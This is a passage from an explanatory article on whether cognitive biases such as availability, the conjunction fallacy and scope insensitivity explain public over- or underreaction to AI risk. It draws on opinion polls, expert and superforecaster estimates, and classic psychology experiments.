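# Do Cognitive Biases Explain Public Overreaction or Underreaction to AI Risk?

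## What it means to blame a bias for an attitude to AI risk

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from lost jobs and criminal misuse to loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Psychologists, philosophers and columnists have tried to explain why the public fears these harms as much or as little as it does. Many of them cite cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have studied in experiments for more than half a century.

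Writers have used bias to explain both overreaction and underreaction to AI risk. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that the *Terminator* films, in which a supercomputer tries to exterminate humanity, may lead people to worry about superintelligent AI more than the danger warrants. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argues that people who hear of a 10% chance of extinction stay calm because the danger is too abstract and remote to stir much emotion. That figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at the AI company Anthropic and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

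So commentators accuse the public of both overreacting and underreacting to AI risk. These charges conflict only if they concern the same people, the same harm and the same kind of attitude. One person might, for example, overestimate the chance of catastrophe and still do too little about it. Commentators seldom say which people, harm or attitude they mean.

### Heuristic, bias and standard of correctness

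A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works and sometimes misleads. A bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) uses a similar definition from evolutionary psychology, in which a biased mind reliably produces beliefs that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality".

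In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) describes a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told 88 undergraduates about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was single, outspoken and very bright, cared about discrimination, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% thought it likelier that Linda was both a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller.

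The heuristic here is to judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so the statement with the feminist detail seems more likely. The standard of correctness is a rule of probability theory, p(A and B) ≤ p(A). Among a thousand women who fit Linda's description, every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber the bank tellers. We can therefore tell that the ranking is wrong without knowing anything about Linda. The bias is people's regular tendency to rate the combined statement as more likely, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

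Judgments about AI can rarely be tested so cleanly, but Roy-Stang and Davies suggest one that could be. Researchers could ask people how likely it is that Meta will create artificial general intelligence (AI more capable than the average human in nearly all domains) this century, and how likely it is that anyone will. A person who gives Meta the higher number has made a mistake, whatever happens. They could correct it by lowering the estimate for Meta or raising the estimate for everyone together, and the rule of probability does not determine which. Such a test can reveal muddled thinking about AI, but it cannot show that someone is too frightened or too calm without an estimate of how large the danger is.

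Biases about compound events could also lead people to either overestimate or underestimate AI risk. In an experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies describe, participants could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag with 90%. The first bet has a 1 − 0.9⁷ chance of winning, about 52%, and the second has a 0.9⁷ chance, about 48%. Participants consistently preferred the second. Yudkowsky argues that people will underestimate the risk of extinction because it resembles the first bet, in that any of several routes could lead to it. But the Linda problem suggests that people would overestimate the likelihood of a single detailed story, whether it describes an AI takeover or how engineers will keep AI safe.

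### Four things that "attitude" can mean

Writers on AI risk use "attitude" and its near-synonyms for at least four things.

A probability judgment is an estimate of how likely some harm is. Worry is a feeling, and Wiggins's argument depends on separating it from probability, since he thinks people can hear a high number and feel very little. Priority is the rank a person gives to AI among other problems. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, explains low priority without appealing to bias, arguing that most people have bigger problems. Behaviour is what people do, and Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, uses it as evidence when he travels about London, sees people reading books and finds no sign of panic.

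One person can be high on some of the four and low on others. A passenger on Oliver's train might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five, lie awake over it and still read a novel on the way to work, because nothing a passenger can do on a train makes AI safer. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence about belief. Someone behind on the rent may rank AI tenth among their worries and still estimate the risk accurately.

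The distinction also determines which psychological research is relevant. The availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, is primarily a theory of probability judgments. Scope insensitivity, concern that barely rises with the number of victims, is mostly about priorities and willingness to pay. The bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave an emergency to others, is about behaviour. Roy-Stang and Davies similarly distinguish how people perceive a risk, what they prioritise and whether they act. An experiment on one of these is weak evidence about the others until someone has measured how they are linked.

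### Two catalogues of biases

Yudkowsky did much to bring this research into the debate about AI. He drafted his chapter in 2006, and it appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He wrote it to warn people who estimate such risks professionally about their own reasoning, and explaining public opinion was at most a side interest. Its ten headings are availability, hindsight bias, "black swans" (rare and enormous events), the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the affect heuristic (judging risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling), scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy.

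He chose errors that general psychology had documented well because, he wrote, there was "not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks", meaning risks to the survival of humanity. His claims about extinction were inferences from those errors. In discussing availability, for instance, he reported that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, then suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody has ever seen it happen. This inference is plausible, but he had no measurements of what people believed about extinction.

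He had even less on AI itself. He observed that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He also recalled that when he first thought about future technologies, he felt no anxiety about AI, which he later attributed to the large benefits he expected from it. His chapter uses films to explain both overreaction and underreaction. He wrote that films about murderous machines contaminate forecasts, and that films in which somebody saves the world may help explain why so few people act.

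Roy-Stang and Davies, cognitive scientists at Carleton University, extended the list to twenty headings and applied all of them to AI. They gathered candidates from Yudkowsky's chapter, two papers on biases in management and an online list by a consultancy, the Decision Lab. They then removed biases for which they found weaker evidence or could think of no meaningful AI example. The additions include normalcy bias (assuming, despite a warning, that things will go on as usual), optimism and pessimism, the bandwagon effect and the "ostrich effect" (avoiding bad news). Neither list has a heading for dread, although dread is prominent in popular explanations of alarm.

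Roy-Stang and Davies dropped biases that had no application to AI, so the length of their list of twenty doesn't measure how many biases shape public attitudes to AI risk. They note that researchers have named more than 200 biases, some of them the same bias under different names. With that many to choose from, a commentator can find one to match almost any attitude.

Most entries describe an experiment from general psychology, give an example of how the bias might affect people who think about AI, and propose remedies and often a study. The examples are nearly always hypothetical, and the direction of the error often depends on which one is chosen. Someone who has just seen a film about killer robots might overrate the danger, while people who can recall no extinction might underrate it. Repeated headlines about doom could raise belief in doom, and repeated assurances from companies could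 lower it. The entry on optimism and pessimism, which is the closest to the charge of complacency, expresses doubt that any general conclusion is possible because individuals vary so much.

The proposed studies best show what was still untested in their account, nineteen years after Yudkowsky noted the lack of literature. One would ask people who put the risk of catastrophe this century above 5% whether they believe others are acting, and whether they act themselves. Another would show some participants a headline in which experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10, show others a headline with 1 in 10,000, and record how their feelings about AI changed. The second design is a flawed test of bias, because it is sensible to become more worried on learning that experts consider the risk a thousand times larger.

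### Five conditions for a bias diagnosis

A bias diagnosis is the claim that a named bias explains why people hold a given attitude. It implies both that the bias caused the attitude and that the attitude is mistaken, but the first can be true without the second. Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are fresh evidence about a threat, from extrinsic causes, which are everything else. They add that an extrinsic cause can do good, as a climate film with no new facts might if it raised worry to a level that better fits the problem. Similarly, if *Terminator* moves a viewer's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 1% to 5% and the evidence warrants 10%, the estimate has become more accurate, though for a bad reason.

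Anyone who blames a bias for a public attitude needs a benchmark for judging that attitude. They also have to show that the bias is real, carries over to the public, pushes in the right direction strongly enough to explain the attitude, and fits the evidence better than rival explanations.

Public concern about AI can be called too high or too low only relative to a benchmark, the level of concern that the evidence warrants. Yet Wiggins sets aside whether the extinction estimates are reasonable, Agar and Vilaça do not analyze how likely the threat is, and Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, declines to evaluate the predictions. Public calm needs explaining if Hubinger's figure is about right, but some of it may be good judgment if the figure is far too high. Expert opinion is the obvious candidate for a benchmark, but Drezner argues in *Why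 Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts, like other citizens, draw on fiction through the availability heuristic.

The effect must be real, which in psychology means that other researchers can reproduce it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that psychologists had already tested the obvious objections and that the results had survived. In the wider field, however, Roy-Stang and Davies report failed replications in research on social priming, the supposed unconscious influence of social cues on behaviour, though they keep priming on their list. A later replication did reproduce the Linda effect, with an error rate of 58%.

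Carry-over is the question of whether a laboratory effect also operates in the wider public, on the subject at issue. Students who rank statements alone and for no reward are in a different position from citizens who have heard about AI for years from colleagues, politicians and the news. In the Linda replication, a modest payment for correct answers cut the error rate to 33%, and participants who could consult two others erred only 17% of the time. Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary starting number on later estimates, is harder to reduce, and Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which payment did not reduce it. No single correction applies to all biases, so researchers have to check each one on AI itself.

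A bias can be real and affect attitudes to AI risk, yet explain very little of the public's error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, that the evidence warrants 5%, and that exposure to films adds two percentage points. Films would then account for two of the fifteen points of excess. The bias must also push attitudes in the direction of the error it is meant to explain. For availability, we can't know the direction without finding out what comes to people's minds when they think about AI.

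Finally, the bias has to explain the attitude better than rival explanations do. One rival explanation of calm is Robbins's point about bigger problems. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes alarm to the AI industry's success in setting the terms of debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Political identity and trust are other possible causes, and several causes may operate together. To choose between these explanations, researchers need cases where their predictions differ. If images from films drive the fear of AI, people who have seen many films about AI should be more afraid than otherwise similar people who have seen few. If distrust of AI companies drives it, then among people who have seen the same films, those who trust the companies less should be more afraid.

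## Opinion polls and the problem of a benchmark

Polls from 2026 show that most Americans worry about AI, including as a threat to human survival, but very few rank it among the country's leading issues. A commentator could cite the first finding as evidence of overreaction and the second as evidence of underreaction. To justify either claim, the commentator would need to know what the pollsters measured and have a benchmark to judge it against.

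### What people told pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all adults, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

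Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Respondents had to choose between the two, so the share who worry about agents at all could be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

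For a third poll, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It ran the poll online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). Of those asked, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). All three polls appeared in a month when an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown, so they may partly reflect that month's news.

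Germans gave a more mixed answer. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 adults from a panel that roughly matched the German population in age, gender, social status and region. Participants rated statements about AI in ten years' time on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to a scale from −100% to +100%. On average, participants leaned towards expecting that humans will no longer be able to control AI (+18.1%) and against expecting that AI will destroy humanity (−19.8%).

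### Concern, probability, priority and policy

The share of people who count as concerned about AI depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally both. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". One could therefore put the concerned share at 47%, 52% or 73%, or at 89% by adding Pew's 52% and 37%.

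These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of probability. A homeowner may be somewhat concerned about fire, and insure against it, while putting the chance of a fire this year well below 1%. Quinnipiac's wording is also broad. "Could potentially" covers remote possibilities, a threat to survival may stop short of extinction, and "future" sets no date. The 73% figure is consistent with a typical respondent putting the chance of extinction at 1% or at 40%.

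*Politico*'s categories are closer to probabilities, but nobody knows what number a respondent means by "moderate". Asking for numbers has its own problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the institute supplemented with public surveys. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million when the question used odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The odds version also gave people examples of very unlikely events, so the format alone may not explain the drop. Even so, a person who thinks extinction is "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

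People can say that AI poses a high risk and still give it low priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue. The magazine's pollster, Lakshya Jain, suggests that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives.

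The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though. With only two issues to name, a voter who fears that AI will take jobs may name the economy. When asked to choose, voters lean towards worrying about AI disrupting the economy rather than AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Few people raise AI unprompted, however. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes earlier surveys in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when naming risks in their own words.

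Questions about policy produce the largest majorities. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Support for stopping development depends on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. *Politico*'s respondents chose between a pause (48%) and continued development (31%), which left no obvious option for people who wanted to slow down without stopping.

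Policy preferences are also weak evidence of what people believe about the risk. Even a small chance of great harm can justify a precaution with few drawbacks. Distrust can justify one too, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Academic research has not resolved these ambiguities. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. It also found almost no empirical studies of attitudes to artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most extinction scenarios involve.

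### Candidates for a benchmark

Even if pollsters could get a reliable probability from every respondent, a critic would still need a benchmark to judge whether the public overreacts or underreacts, and the people best placed to supply one disagree with one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Another set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, as reproduced in Sizzltek's copy of a Wikipedia article. The table lists these estimates alongside the personal estimate of Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

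| Who gave the estimate | Harm from AI | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median tournament expert, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median AI expert, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
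| Median AI expert, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% | Sizzltek |
| Mean of the same survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 14.4% | Sizzltek |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% | Axios |

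The gap between the first row and the last is larger than it looks because the estimates cover different periods. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Hubinger's figure is at least 200 times as high.

Superforecasters have the best record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. The tournament's experts know more about the subject, but they may already have been unusually worried. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of these experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that devotes much of its effort to existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Argument did little to close the gap between the two groups, and the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, although it paid them for persuading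 others.

For its later project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of an AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. So choosing a benchmark partly means choosing between general forecasting skill and knowledge of the field.

Researchers at AI companies have a different advantage, since they may know about systems that the public has not seen. Yet people who fear AI are probably more likely to go into safety research, and those who fear it most may refuse to work for an AI company. The first effect raises the average estimate of risk inside a company and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is stronger. Companies may also gain from making their products sound powerful. In *Politico*'s poll, 26% of respondents thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing,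 while about half thought they were sincere.

The benchmark also depends on facts about AI that are still disputed. The experts in the 2026 panel considered catastrophe five times as likely in a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 as in one where it remains a capable assistant. By their estimates, a citizen who expects rapid progress should give a much higher probability of catastrophe than one who expects slow progress.

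The benchmark also depends on the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. That looks far more alarming than anything in the table, but *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study of 272 experts, explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Someone could agree that the risk is intolerable and still think extinction very unlikely.

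Another approach is to estimate AI risk from groups of comparable past events, as *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does. One group treats superintelligent AI as a newly dominant species and looks at what humans have done in that position, such as how much of the Earth's surface they use and how far wildlife has declined. The estimates in this group ranged from less than one in a billion to 50%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 5.99% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%, more than 400 times lower. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while very low ones pull the geometric mean down sharply. A critic could therefore get very different benchmarks from the same history by choosing a different method of averaging.

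Expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, seems to avoid the disagreement. In a world of about eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. Both figures are large enough to suggest that AI deserves a higher place than voters gave it in The Argument's poll, whichever group of forecasters is right.

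But this benchmark is for setting priorities, not for deciding what probability to believe or how anxious to feel. Priority also depends on whether public action would reduce the risk and on what people would lose if useful technology were delayed. The method still requires a probability, since at odds of one in a billion the expected number of deaths from extinction falls to eight.

### Academic experts and the public on 71 scenarios

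Comparing experts directly with the public might seem to avoid the need for a correct number. In one of the most detailed comparisons, Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years and gave each participant a random 15. Participants judged how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be and whether they would see it as positive or negative.

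For the expert group, the researchers contacted about 450 AI researchers through their own networks and public email lists, and kept 119 responses after removing unsuitable ones. Most respondents worked in Germany. Half had five years' experience or less with AI, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of it.

On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The differences were small overall but large on some statements. The table uses the converted scale, on which zero is the midpoint.

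| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all statements | +25.2% | +12.7% | +19.3% | +34.7% |
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | +30.7% | +42.3% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | +18.1% | +43.9% | +57.2% |
| independently drives automobiles | +60.2% | +68.9% | −11.1% | +36.1% |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5% | +45.7% | +46.4% | +48.7% |
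| knows everything about me | +34.6% | +43.8% | +74.4% | +60.8% |

The public rated AI destroying humanity as more likely than the experts did, averaging about 3.0 on the original six-point scale against the experts' 1.6. This gap is weaker evidence of public overreaction than it looks. Each person saw only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each one. The public's answers also stayed closer to the middle of the scale across the whole survey. People who have no idea whether something will happen may tick a point near the middle, which makes it look as if they expect roughly even odds.

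The risk ratings are even harder to interpret. Experts rated AI that knows everything about them as a greater risk than AI that destroys humanity. They almost certainly didn't mean it would be worse, so they probably rated the destruction of humanity lower because they thought it unlikely. Brauner and colleagues think the answers are closer to emotional reactions than to careful weighing of outcomes.

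Even a perfectly measured gap between experts and the public would not show which group was wrong, and both may be. The experts know more about how AI works, but the questions were mostly about its effects on society, and Brauner and colleagues note that experts are usually only slightly better than laypeople at such forecasts. Experts may also have entered the field because they were hopeful about it.

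Part of the disagreement between experts and the public may come from different values rather than mistakes. In the researchers' model of how people judged AI overall, perceived benefits counted about three times as much as perceived risks among experts and about twice as much among the public. How much weight someone gives to possible losses depends on their values, and no fact about AI makes either group's weighting correct.

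On other questions the gap is reversed. The 2026 forecasting panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Yet the public was more pessimistic about AI overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. If these experts are the benchmark, the public is too pessimistic about AI's overall effects but not worried enough about a disaster of this kind.

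### One respondent, several verdicts

Maria, an invented respondent, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. She tells a pollster that she is somewhat concerned and supports slower development, and that her top two issues are health care and the cost of living.

Maria's estimate of 2% is more than five times too high if the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right. A critic who trusts them could call her alarmed and suggest that films have made extinction easy to imagine. She is slightly too calm by the tournament experts' median of 3%, and badly complacent by Hubinger's estimate, since he sees more risk in the next ten years than she sees in the rest of the century. A critic who trusts him could blame optimism bias. Her 2% also implies 160 million expected deaths, which makes her list of issues look odd even if her probability is right. Critics could not find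 out which of these verdicts is correct by studying how she reached her beliefs, because those beliefs are the same in every case.

The real public also disagrees widely about the risk. Read literally, the 17% of *Politico*'s respondents who called the risk "almost certain" gave a higher estimate than any in the first table. The 22% who saw a very small risk or none may agree with the superforecasters, but their estimates are far below Hubinger's. If he is right, the first group overestimates the danger and the second underestimates it, and a single bias that pushed everyone in one direction could not explain both errors.

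## Laboratory evidence behind the charge of alarm: availability, affect and probability neglect

Anyone who thinks the public is too alarmed about AI can cite laboratory research on three effects. People may overrate a danger because examples of it come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) or because they dislike its source (the affect heuristic). They may also fear an outcome so much that they ignore how unlikely it is (probability neglect). Psychologists established these effects with tasks very different from judging AI risk, such as counting names and pricing electric shocks.

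### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, introduced the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall instances of it. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference. However, Tversky and Kahneman had deliberately picked letters for which judging by how easily words come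 to mind gives the wrong answer, and only eight consonants are more common in third place. The explanation is also disputed. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point to later work that found little evidence that difficulty of recall causes the error.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because it measured recall directly. Participants heard a list of names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those who wrote down the names they could remember recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

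In both experiments the correct answer can be found by counting, but nobody can count AI catastrophes. Tversky and Kahneman recognised this limit and offered their closing remarks on unique events as speculation. They suggested that people judge such events by constructing scenarios, so that an event seems probable if a compelling story comes to mind and almost impossible if none does. As an illustration, for which they had no data, they supposed that many readers had seen a film about an accidental nuclear war and afterwards felt that one was more likely.

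Tversky and Kahneman also believed that psychologists could sometimes tell whether a judgment was too high or too low by studying the heuristic behind it, even when nobody knew the true probability. If so, a critic could diagnose overreaction to AI without a benchmark. But the critic would still have to know that the images in people's minds exaggerate the danger. Tversky and Kahneman knew that easy recall was misleading about the letter K because they could check it against a count of English words.

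### Judged causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), is the best-known application of availability to risk. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes of death and chose the more common one in each pair. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

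In another experiment, students estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the rest. The table gives some of this group's results. Its last column compares each estimate with what the group's overall pattern would predict for a cause of that frequency.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by predicted estimate |
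|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.70 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The students also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, than for less dramatic ones of similar frequency, such as diabetes and asthma.

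The students put homicide at less than half its true number and cancer at about a seventh, although popular accounts often say that people overestimate dramatic deaths. These estimates were high only compared with their even lower estimates for other common causes. An "overestimated" risk in this literature can therefore be one that people underestimate.

The researchers suspected that news coverage had distorted the students' estimates. In 184 issues of a local newspaper, they found reports of 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes, although suicide was a more common cause of death than homicide. The number of deaths the newspaper reported from a cause correlated at almost 0.6 with how far students' estimates for that cause exceeded the overall pattern. Combs and Slovic extended this work to two newspapers in 1979, and Yudkowsky reports that they found correlations of 0.85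 and 0.89 between selective reporting and errors of judgment. Neither study varied what people read, so the correlations cannot show that newspapers caused the errors, and editors and readers may both pay more attention to violent deaths.

### What later researchers made of the same deaths

Hertwig and colleagues argue that random error could produce much of the apparent tendency to overestimate rare causes. If people's estimates contain a lot of random error, they will on average overestimate the rarest causes and underestimate the most common, just as very tall parents tend to have children who are shorter than they are. The pattern also depends on how researchers sort the data. When Hertwig's team sorted the causes in a new set of German estimates by their true numbers, people seemed to overestimate the rare ones. When the team sorted them by the estimates, the causes that people thought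 were rare turned out to be more common than people thought. The two patterns did not mirror each other perfectly, so random error may not explain everything.

Random error would not explain higher estimates for dramatic causes of death than for quiet ones. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested whether people's estimates differ in this way, using the original American data and two later studies, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then compared their rank order in the media, in people's judgments and in the mortality statistics. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's judgments showed the same distortion only in the American data, where the evidence for it was moderate. Across the three studies combined, the data were five to seven times as probable if drama made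 no difference to people's judgments as if it did.

The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their judgments in all three studies. Pachur concludes that people may discount examples from the media when they judge how common something is. His evidence is limited because he helped conduct both of the later studies, which were small, and because comparing ranks can miss finer distortions. He also examined estimates of how often deaths occur, and accepts that the news may still affect how worried people are.

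These findings make availability a poor explanation for alarm about extinction. No one can recall an acquaintance killed by an AI beyond human control, so relying on memories of real events would lead people to worry too little about a catastrophe that has never happened. Yudkowsky made the same inference about extinction in general. But people may know victims of job loss or fraud involving AI. Someone whose friends have lost work to AI may become more worried, and that worry may be justified.

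### Imagined events and the ease of recall

Availability can produce too much concern about extinction only if imagined or fictional events count as examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that imagination could raise or lower people's estimates of risk. A planner who vividly pictures everything that might go wrong on an expedition may think it extremely dangerous, while one who cannot conceive of some of the dangers will underestimate the risk.

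There is some experimental evidence that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, or less likely if it is hard to imagine. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then thought the candidate they had imagined was more likely to win. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus. Some imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and afterwards thought they were more likely to catch it. Others struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and thought they were less likely to catch it.

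By analogy, picturing a robot army might raise people's estimates of AI risk, while struggling to picture a gradual loss of control over institutions might lower them. But elections and illnesses are familiar, and the researchers asked for judgments soon after the exercise. Viewers also know that films are invented. If people discount real deaths in the news, they may discount fictional ones even more, although they have no personal examples of AI takeover to rely on instead. Only experiments with science-fiction material can settle whether films have this effect.

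The number of examples people can list is also a poor guide to what they will conclude. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because the last few examples were hard to find. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined hundreds of such studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that selective publication had exaggerated the effect by up to a third, and that the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of it.

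This research suggests that a person who easily thinks of two ways AI could destroy humanity might find the danger more credible than one who struggles to list ten. Critics who blame alarm on the number of films about killer machines would have to show that people find such disasters easy to imagine and treat that ease as evidence.

### Good and bad feelings about a technology

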